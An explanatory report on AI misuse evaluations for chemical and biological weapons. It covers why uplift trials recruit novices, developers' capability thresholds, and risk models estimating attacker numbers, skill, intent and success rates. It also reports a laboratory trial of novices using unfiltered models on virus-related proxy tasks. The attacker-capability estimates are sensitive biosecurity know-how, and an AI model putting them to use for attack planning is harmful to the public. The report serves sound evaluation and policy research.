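# Why AI misuse evaluations focus on novices, and what measuring uplift to experts would require

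## What do AI misuse evaluations measure, and who counts as a novice or an expert?

An AI misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, governments and outside laboratories run some of their own, and the results inform decisions about safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report theirs publicly, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who have run experiments of this kind. The best-known evaluations concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

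### Uplift is a difference

AI misuse evaluations aim to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools already available to them. Measuring uplift requires comparing the results of people who have the model with those of people who don't, so the model's score on its own isn't enough.

A baking example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model scores 92 out of 100 on a written pastry exam, and researchers then ask people to bake. Those who have the model also have the internet.

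| Who bakes | What the comparison group has | Task and score | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home cooks | Recipes and videos online | Croissants, marks out of 100 | 55 | 60 | 5 marks |
| Home cooks | Nothing | Croissants, marks out of 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 marks |
| Home cooks | Recipes and videos online | A written plan for the bake, marks out of 100 | 50 | 80 | 30 marks |
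| Pastry cooks | Recipes and videos online | Croissants, marks out of 100 | 88 | 90 | 2 marks |
| Pastry cooks | Recipes and videos online | Croissants, minutes taken | 240 | 160 | 80 minutes |

A hypothetical AI model scores 92 on a baking exam, but its measured uplift depends on who uses it and what they are compared with. Home cooks using the model gain little over those with recipe sites, because the sites already hold most of the advice and the cooks still have to work the dough by hand. If the comparison group has no recipes, the measured uplift rises to 30, even though the cooks using the model bake no better than before. Pastry cooks gain almost nothing in quality but save a third of their time. Anyone designing an uplift evaluation therefore has to choose the actor, the baseline, the task and the scoring.

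*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, lists conflicting definitions of "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any rise in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines uplift as capabilities that an actor could not find anywhere else, which would seem to exclude time savings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defines it as a gain in the ability of someone who is not a subject-matter expert. By that definition, a model cannot give an expert uplift, however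 much it helps.

The baseline is what the comparison group may use, usually the internet without an AI model. Enforcing this limit is getting harder. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. Developers also differ on the date of the baseline. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. A fixed year lets evaluators see small gains add up, which they could miss if they compared each model only with last year's tools. But over time, a fixed baseline becomes less representative of the tools an attacker would actually have.

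Evaluators cannot have people carry out the dangerous task itself, so they ask for written plans or set proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. Both methods cover a small part of what an attacker might try, and a null result on one pathway is little evidence about the others. Uplift estimates from different kinds of task are not directly comparable either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), warns against directly comparing those from written benchmarks, computer analysis and laboratory work.

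Scoring an evaluation requires deciding how much uplift is enough. Developers refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves each developer to judge for itself. Gupta and colleagues call a gain material if it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for multiple comparisons, and covers at least a tenth of the scale. The gain must also appear both when people plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues against any single yes-or-no verdict because uplift is too poorly defined. It proposes recording success at several points in a procedure and observing how people use the model.

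### Three kinds of evidence

Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. They are cheap, and evaluators can put the same questions to every new model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam in troubleshooting specialised laboratory work, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, against 22.1 per cent for virologists answering within their own areas, as Chan and colleagues report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gives that model 58 per cent on an updated version. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

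These margins over specialists are large, but the scores are still for a model alone. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that existing benchmarks almost all check for right answers rather than for an advantage over ordinary search, and that they ignore differences in ability between adversaries. A benchmark can give the same mark for a question answered in any textbook as for one that would stump most professionals.

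In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous capability and rate the help it gives them. Anthropic's raters use a scale from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means that it is as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The method is good for finding out whether a model can produce something dangerous at all, but raters imagine the comparison with a textbook or a colleague instead of testing it. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it equal to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell who was right. The scale also mixes how much an expert gains with how good an adviser the model would be. These can differ because a model that equals a knowledgeable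 specialist might transform a novice's work while adding very little to a specialist's.

An uplift trial compares how people with and without a model perform on the same task. Researchers usually assign participants at random so that they can attribute a difference between the groups to the model. In a crossover trial, each participant works both with and without the model and serves as their own comparison. Trials are the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly, but they are slow and expensive, and each new model requires new participants. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, on subjects from biology to software, ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Developers sometimes update the model during a trial. Participants also know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect their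 work. In misuse studies, students or professionals stand in for attackers, whom researchers cannot recruit, but they lack an attacker's motives.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends red teaming with biosafety experts to learn whether a model can generate or assess ideas, and uplift studies to learn whether it helps non-experts with troubleshooting. Experts therefore appear in this literature mostly as judges of a model or of novices' work, and researchers much less often measure the experts' own performance. One exception, listed by Gupta and colleagues, is a 2024 trial by OpenAI in which half of the 100 participants were experts.

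### Helpful-only models and capability thresholds

Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests, and evaluators can't tell from a test score whether a model refused or didn't know the answer. To measure a model's full ability, they often test a helpful-only version, which lacks the refusal training. Anthropic used an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for red teaming and uplift trials, and found that even this version occasionally refused. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the outside evaluator's tests of both the planned launch version of OpenAI's model and a "railfree" version. Helpful-only results show more help than an ordinary customer would get from the released model.

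The strength of a model's safeguards can depend on the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, but the people who face the fewest safeguards are still likely to have relevant training.

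Developers act on test results through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the company applied High safeguards without definitive evidence of such help, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2, for replacing the rare experts needed to make novel ones. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, but applies the matching protections anyway. An evaluation can therefore lead a developer to strengthen safeguards without proving uplift,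 if it makes uplift hard to rule out.

### From untrained person to state programme

A novice has little or no training in the relevant science. An expert has advanced training or professional experience in that science, so a chemist with a doctorate may be a novice in virology. Science graduates and people who have taken a course or two fall in between.

The remaining actors are defined by more than skill. An insider is a skilled person, such as a biodefence scientist, whose authorised access to dangerous materials or facilities distinguishes them from equally trained colleagues elsewhere. A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or pays for, with staff, laboratories and time.

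Chan and colleagues expect a model to help each type of actor differently. A lone actor gets information and troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can do more with the same information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders can get past checks on identity and authorisation, which makes safeguards in the model less effective against them. States should gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement might matter more in absolute terms because they have specialists and advanced laboratories to use it. The review also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, since they ask better questions and can judge the answers, while experts in the field would mainly gain speed and breadth. These expectations are plausible, but they come from reasoning about the actors, and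 trials have not compared these groups on the same task.

### Where studies draw the line

The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study has unusually explicit eligibility rules. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with some technical education, but not much, and set a minimum and a maximum for each kind of weapon.

| Domain | Floor | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
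| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science; anatomy, nutrition and ecology do not count | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the life sciences, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in physics or a related field, with coursework on radiation or nuclear science |
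| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Advanced Placement classes, which American pupils take at secondary school, count towards the minimum requirement. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and manual vetting helped reduce the number to 527.

They left out people below the floor because someone with no training could not act on a model's instructions and would meet obstacles at every stage. They give two reasons for the ceiling. Skilled people can already plan or carry out an attack unaided, so including them would inflate the measured effect, and safety frameworks are about people whom a model newly enables.

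Experts' existing skill does not inflate the measured uplift in a trial with a comparison group, because it raises both groups' scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as the pastry cooks' 88 does. If anything, a high starting score leaves less room for a gain. The policy argument for excluding experts remains, but it assumes that they need no help, and a study that excludes them cannot test that assumption.

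Other organisations define skill levels differently. Anthropic's example of a "basic" background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Both a biology graduate and a physics graduate who never took a life-science course fit that description, but the first is too skilled for Amazon's biological trial and the second is not skilled enough. Microsoft's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in May 2025, would class both as "medium-skilled" and reserve "expert" for people with doctoral-level education in related fields.

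The meaning of "expert" also varies. Gupta and colleagues accepted late-stage doctoral students as technical graders, while for CB-2 Anthropic means one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a planning exercise on a crop disease, Anthropic classed microbiologists with doctorates as generalists to distinguish them from specialists in plant disease.

Skill with AI is separate from skill in science. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might get a different result after six months of practice. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance prior experience with language models across their groups. If researchers don't do this, a trial of novices may partly measure skill at prompting.

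### Why biology dominates

Nine of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues tabulate dealt only or mainly with biology. Biology was also the largest group among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, with six of the 16. One earlier system card from Anthropic has ten sections of biological results, one section on chemical risks, and one that covers both radiological and nuclear risks.

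Part of the explanation is probably that an adviser could help more with some weapons than with others. Anthropic describes the chemical and biological processes it evaluates as prone to failure and requiring a lot of knowledge and skill. In the nuclear case, Gupta and colleagues see the main risk as the illicit acquisition of material, which no academic course prepares anyone for. A developer also cannot simply have its model refuse all questions about biology, because the same knowledge and equipment serve medicine, and Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart. This overlap also makes testing easier, since ordinary laboratory work supplies harmless proxy tasks.

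The public record may exaggerate the tilt, because three of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Results from biology also can't be assumed to hold in the other domains. Gupta and colleagues tested all four domains side by side and found material uplift only in the radiological one, which none of the earlier studies in their table had specifically focused on.

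## Why did testing settle on novices?

The large AI developers mostly ask the same main question about biological weapons, which is whether a model could help someone without much scientific training make one. The Frontier Model Forum compared the safety frameworks of six member companies in May 2025 and found slightly different versions of this question, which it named the "non-expert uplift" threshold. The companies fully agreed only on low-skilled actors, though several also had thresholds for skilled ones. The Forum recommended using the non-expert threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or stronger safeguards. It did not treat crossing the threshold as proof of danger, because information alone may not get anyone past the practical obstacles.

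### The developers' thresholds

Several companies have revised their frameworks since then, but the main thresholds still concern much the same people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. Gupta and colleagues turned Amazon's threshold, as the Forum quoted it, into criteria for their trial.

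| Developer and threshold | Whose ability counts | What the model helps them do | Where skilled actors appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | At the next level up, Critical |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, alone or in groups | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | In a separate threshold, CB-2 |
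| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Nowhere by name |
| Amazon, CBRN weapons | People who are not subject-matter experts | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Nowhere |
| Meta, first chemical and biological outcome | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex scientific work, or increase the impact of a minor attack | In two further outcomes |

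Anthropic's CB-1 threshold developed from an earlier one, CBRN-3, which described the attacker in almost the same words but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic assessed a model against CBRN-3, it assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

Google defines actors by their resources, not their skill. A chemist with a doctorate who works alone has few resources, so Google's level could in principle cover some experts. When explaining how closely developers need to guard a model against theft, Google says it expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most uplift. Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for attacks by the same actors that could do significant but not severe harm.

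Smaller companies have followed a similar pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. The Emirati firm G42 watches for models that could enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. The policy of Magic, a coding start-up, covers both non-experts who make known threats and experts who make new ones.

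Meta departs furthest from the pattern. Its threat scenarios cover state and non-state actors, including both well-resourced groups of skilled people and small cells with little skill. A model that could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios reaches Meta's High level, whoever the actor is, whereas OpenAI counts help to experts only at its Critical level. The first version of Meta's framework required a model to "uniquely enable" a scenario, which help to already capable people would rarely do. Such help can more easily meet the newer standard, "substantially contribute."

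### People whom a model newly enables

The main argument for testing novices starts from what a decision about a model can change. Someone who could build a weapon unaided can do so whether or not a company releases its model. Withholding the model, or guarding it, makes a difference only to people who would otherwise fail. For any group of people, the harm that a model adds is roughly:

*number of people × share who attempt an attack × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm from a successful attack*

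For experts who would succeed anyway, the difference in brackets is zero, so their number and intentions do not matter. Novices start with a near-zero chance of success, so they have almost the whole range to gain. This is why Gupta and colleagues, who excluded experts from their trial, call experts "not the marginal risk population".

OpenAI and Meta apply a related principle when they choose which risks to track. Both require an outcome to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without AI. Both also count an outcome as net new if it is new only at that scale, by that threat actor or for that cost. A known weapon would therefore be net new if a model let a novice make it, or if it let an expert make it at a tenth of the cost or on a much larger scale. The principle can also apply to experts, although developers have mostly used it to reason about novices.

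The marginal-actor argument also depends on the untested premise that skilled people need no help, which Gupta and colleagues extend even to biology graduates. By contrast, Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that about 20 per cent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 1 per cent of science and engineering graduates could make a known virus in a laboratory.

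The two sets of assumptions concern different tasks. Gupta and colleagues consider all four kinds of weapon and include people who could only plan an attack, while Righetti considers the practical work behind one difficult kind. Still, if the 20 per cent is even roughly right, most biologists with doctorates could not already do this work, and a model could help them a good deal. It would then be a mistake to leave them out of a trial on the grounds that they need no help.

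### The numbers argument

Another argument for focusing on novices is that experts, though more dangerous individually, are very few. Suppose that a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 hold doctorates in biology, and that one person in a million, expert or not, wants to cause mass harm. That gives about 300 malicious novices and 0.2 malicious experts. The expected harm from a malicious expert would then have to be 1,500 times that from a malicious novice for the two groups to pose an equal risk.

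Expected harm here means the chance of success multiplied by the damage. If an expert were 100 times as likely as a novice to succeed and did the same damage, the novices would still account for 15 times as much expected harm in total. The same comparison applies to what a model adds, using the increase in each person's expected harm.

The ratio of 1,500 depends on who counts as a novice. The 300 million include children and many adults who could do nothing with technical advice, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern people with a basic technical background. Righetti estimates that about 20 million science and engineering graduates worldwide could afford the equipment, as could about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Using these groups lowers the ratio to about 133.

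The calculation also assumes, without evidence, that intent is equally common in both groups. Righetti estimates that capable people with doctorates are ten times as likely as capable graduates to attempt such an attack in a given year, which lowers the ratio to about 13. Righetti also estimates that the doctorate holders are about 40 times as likely to succeed, counting both laboratory work and the rest of the operation. On these figures, the small group of experts poses about three times the risk of the much larger group of graduates, before accounting for any effect of AI.

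None of this proves that experts matter more, because nobody has good data on intent and the estimate of it is little better than a guess. Righetti rates the evidence on it as low and notes that experts disagree. But novices' greater numbers don't show that they matter more either, since a tenfold difference in intent would cancel out a tenfold difference in numbers.

Another assumption is that attackers act alone. But a group may need only one member who can do the science, and it can look for one if it has none. The relevant number is then how many groups with harmful aims could recruit an expert, which may have little to do with how many experts already share those aims.

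The numbers argument does not work for a state programme, because a government decides to have a weapon and then hires, persuades or orders scientists to work on it. If one person in a million privately wants mass harm, the expected number among a programme's 1,000 scientists is 0.001, yet all 1,000 are working on weapons. The relevant quantities are how many governments would start or expand such a programme and how much a model would help their staff, neither of which can be found by multiplying a population by a rate of personal malice.

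### A risk model with unequal intent

Righetti models how numbers, skill and intent combine in one scenario. In it, an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The model focuses on epidemics because they could be more catastrophic than most other threats.

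The model multiplies six estimates. Four of them vary with a person's training, and the table gives these for today and for a future in which AI has crossed a threshold. To cross it, an AI system must both raise the share of graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points and help people plan an attack well enough to satisfy an expert panel. The last row is the product of the rows above it, expressed as each group's share of the total, and does not come from Righetti.

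| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would also succeed in the rest of the operation | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
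| Share of the risk | 70%, falling to 18% | 23%, rising to 63% | 8%, rising to 19% |

For every group, Righetti estimates a 20 per cent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and about 2.5 million deaths if it does. After simulating the uncertainty in each estimate, Righetti finds that the annual probability of a lone-actor epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges are very wide, and the probability after the threshold could be anywhere from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

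Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model and had no better data on intent.

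The rounded inputs in the table give probabilities of 0.17 and 1.4 per cent, close enough to the simulated results to show where the risk comes from. People with doctorates account for most of the risk today but only about a tenth of the increase. Graduates account for almost 70 per cent of the increase, and everyone else for the rest. This is good evidence for the developers' choice of people with basic technical backgrounds, and better evidence than the raw head count. It also suggests that Amazon's ceiling, which excludes biology graduates, is too low.

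However, the result comes from a scenario in which AI has already helped graduates a lot. If a model instead doubled the success rate of people with doctorates, as in the table, and helped no one else, the annual probability would rise from 0.17 to 0.29 per cent, an increase of about 70 per cent. Even a flawless trial with novices would find no uplift from that model.

Righetti leaves out state programmes and larger groups, so the model cannot show that lone novices matter more than states. Righetti suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level.

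### Recruiting and comparing participants

Novices are also easier to recruit. Righetti estimates that American universities award about 435,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering each year, compared with about 2,600 doctorates in laboratory biology. A researcher who needs several hundred participants can find them among students and recent graduates, but would struggle to find as many specialists with weeks to spare. None of the human studies that Gupta and colleagues tabulate had more than 50 expert participants, while their own study had 527 novices.

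Novices are also easier to compare because people with almost no laboratory experience start from a similar level. Experts differ so much that chance differences between two small groups can hide a model's effect. A trial too small to detect uplift will often find none, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. A large trial with novices gives a clearer result, but it measures only the uplift to novices.

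That answer can also be used directly in a risk estimate. Righetti defines the laboratory part of the threshold as a trial result in which ten percentage points more graduates succeed over three months with a model than without one. Three months is a reasonable match for real behaviour, since Righetti estimates that most attackers would give up early. Of those who work for a month, about a third would continue to three months and only about 8 per cent to a year. AI would therefore have to help people who stop after three to six months to raise graduates' overall success rate by much. On these estimates, only a small minority would persist for the full year that Anthropic allowed its imagined attackers under CBRN-3.

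But the ease of running a trial with novices is not evidence that novices pose the risk. If developers test novices because they are available and then base safeguards on the results, the evidence behind those safeguards will depend as much on who could be recruited as on who is dangerous. Practicality is a good reason to begin with novices, but it does not justify treating uplift to experts as small because nobody has measured it.

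### Whether experts benefit first

Critics of the focus on novices also argue that uplift to experts is an earlier signal, so a developer that waits for novices to succeed will act too late. Trained people can use an improvement in a model almost immediately, because they know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and already have the practical skills to act on a right one. Novices have to get all of this from the model or learn it as they go. By the time a novice can complete difficult laboratory work with a model's help, people with partial expertise may have been using the same help for much longer to fill the few gaps in their knowledge.

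Some developers rank the risk higher when a model helps people with less training, which fits this claim. In Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, a model poses a Medium risk if it gives an expert some assistance with a known weapon, a High risk if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a general science education, and a Critical risk if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

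OpenAI's assessments followed a similar course under an earlier version of its framework. The company rated o1-preview and o1-mini as "medium" risks because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. It later described its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. These were the company's judgements, not measurements of both groups on the same task. Microsoft's higher levels also require more help, so they cannot show that experts would gain the same amount sooner than novices.

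The strength of the early-signal claim depends on the kind of help a model gives. A model that knows only what is in an undergraduate textbook might help a novice a great deal and a virologist not at all, so uplift would appear among novices first. Experts are more likely to benefit first when a model offers advice beyond the textbook, especially advice that the user has to check or adapt. Current models offer such advice, which makes the claim plausible, but only a trial of participants with several levels of training could confirm which group benefits first.

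Developers can also reply that they add safeguards as a precaution, before a novice has succeeded, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Those safeguards also restrict skilled users of the same product, so a threshold about novices can protect against misuse by experts even if nobody has tested experts.

Anthropic's policy shows that this protection has limits. Its safeguards for CB-1 allow exemptions for trusted users, many of whom are likely to be trained scientists. For CB-1, the policy recommends that a developer show that individuals and relatively small teams would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For CB-2, it recommends that the argument also hold for well-resourced and well-staffed actors. Anthropic also plans to extend its protections to a wider set of uses for CB-2, which suggests that the CB-1 safeguards do not cover everything a skilled team might ask for.

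### Past attackers and the severity of attacks

Several of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo and the American biodefence researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Given that history, it seems odd to test only novices.

Defenders of novice testing can reasonably reply that this record comes from a world without capable AI models, in which people without training could rarely get far enough to become known attackers. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is its technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If AI reduces that difficulty, future attackers may not resemble past ones. The historical cases still show that some highly trained people intend to attack, so a risk estimate cannot set intent to zero for experts.

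Severity is a more serious problem for the focus on novices. The 1,500-to-1 ratio is hard to reach through success rates alone, because an expert can be at most 100 times as likely to succeed as a novice with even a 1 per cent chance. It is much easier to reach through differences in the number of deaths, which might range from none to millions.

Most known plots have been near the bottom of that range. Gupta and colleagues draw on a database that includes 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Only 23 led to use, and none caused 100 or more casualties. The database also has 387 chemical plots, of which 214 led to use and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. Most attempts fell far short of a catastrophe, though these figures do not separate trained attackers from untrained ones.

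The developers' frameworks link the worst outcomes to skilled people. OpenAI's Critical level concerns an expert who develops a highly dangerous new threat, which the company warns could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic limits CB-2 to weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A novice who succeeded with a known weapon could still kill a great many people, but both companies expect the most extreme harm to require new weapons, which they expect only people with rare expertise to develop.

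Righetti's model cannot be used to compare this with the effect of the larger number of novices, because it assumes the same chance of starting an epidemic and the same death toll for every group. In the model's scenario where AI also helps attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million. If that kind of help were useful mainly to people with advanced training, much of the additional harm would come through experts, and a trial of novices working with known agents would miss it.

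## What have trials with novices found?

In an early RAND trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

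OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students at most a mild uplift. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as conclusive, given the limits of both designs. Since then, researchers have recruited more people, given them stronger models and, in two cases, had them do laboratory work instead of writing plans. Models have helped novices a great deal with exam questions, but much less with carrying out a project from start to finish.

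### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest hands-on trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. These proxy tasks used low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

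In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) defined a novice as anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. This definition is based more on practical experience than on knowledge. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from the biological sciences, so many had probably encountered the theory before.

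The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the safety filters that normally screen biological questions. Everyone first took a four-hour class in using language models. They then received safety training and a stocked laboratory, and were told what to achieve but not how to do it. Participants worked on the study's laptops, which blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four people in that group later reported occasional help from AI. The scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

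The preregistered main measure was whether participants finished all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). Subject-matter experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, overestimating both groups, especially the one with models.

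So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If the odds had doubled, about 12 per cent of people would have finished with models, and if they had tripled, about 17 per cent would have.

Very large effects are harder to reconcile with the data. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about ten percentage points worse with models to about seven points better. This excludes both the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected and the ten-point gain used as the threshold in the risk model by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. That threshold, however, concerns graduates who work for three months.

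Beyond the headline result, people with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in cell culture, where 69 per cent of them kept their cells alive and growing to the required standard, against 55 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.059). The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates on this task was statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons.

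Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, which would raise a 10 per cent success rate to about 14 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and turned to it because so few people had finished.

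They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with models than without had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 21 comparisons are not independent. Still, people with models do seem to have got further before failing. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the contrast with the main result partly to how few people finished everything. When only about 6 per cent do, one or two lucky participants can reverse the order of the groups.

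Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the result. The author considers the baseline almost as valuable as the result, because specialists had disagreed about what novices could do with the internet alone. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Its results apply to models from mid-2025, which developers have long since replaced.

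### Wrong advice

Some readers thought the Active Site result confirmed that hands-on skill was the obstacle, while others thought the models had not been good enough. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see which explanation fitted better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined one core task that begins with planning at a computer, where a model should be most useful.

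Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original records listed 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed which they used. Based on the materials they used, only 29 people reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The explanation for the failures depends on how many people had workable plans. If 56 did, only 21 per cent of them succeeded at the bench, and manual skill looks like the main barrier. If 29 did, 41 per cent of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper estimate of hands-on success, since the people who planned badly might have failed at the bench anyway.

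If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, roughly 25 would have completed the task, or about 32 per cent of the whole group. The actual figure was 16 per cent, against 18 per cent in the internet group. Bad advice could therefore explain a good part of the missing uplift on this task, but not all the failures, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

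The internet group probably made planning mistakes too. Hong and colleagues found that people with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of people without models. To find out how much the models' errors reduced the measured uplift, researchers would need to apply the stricter count to both groups.

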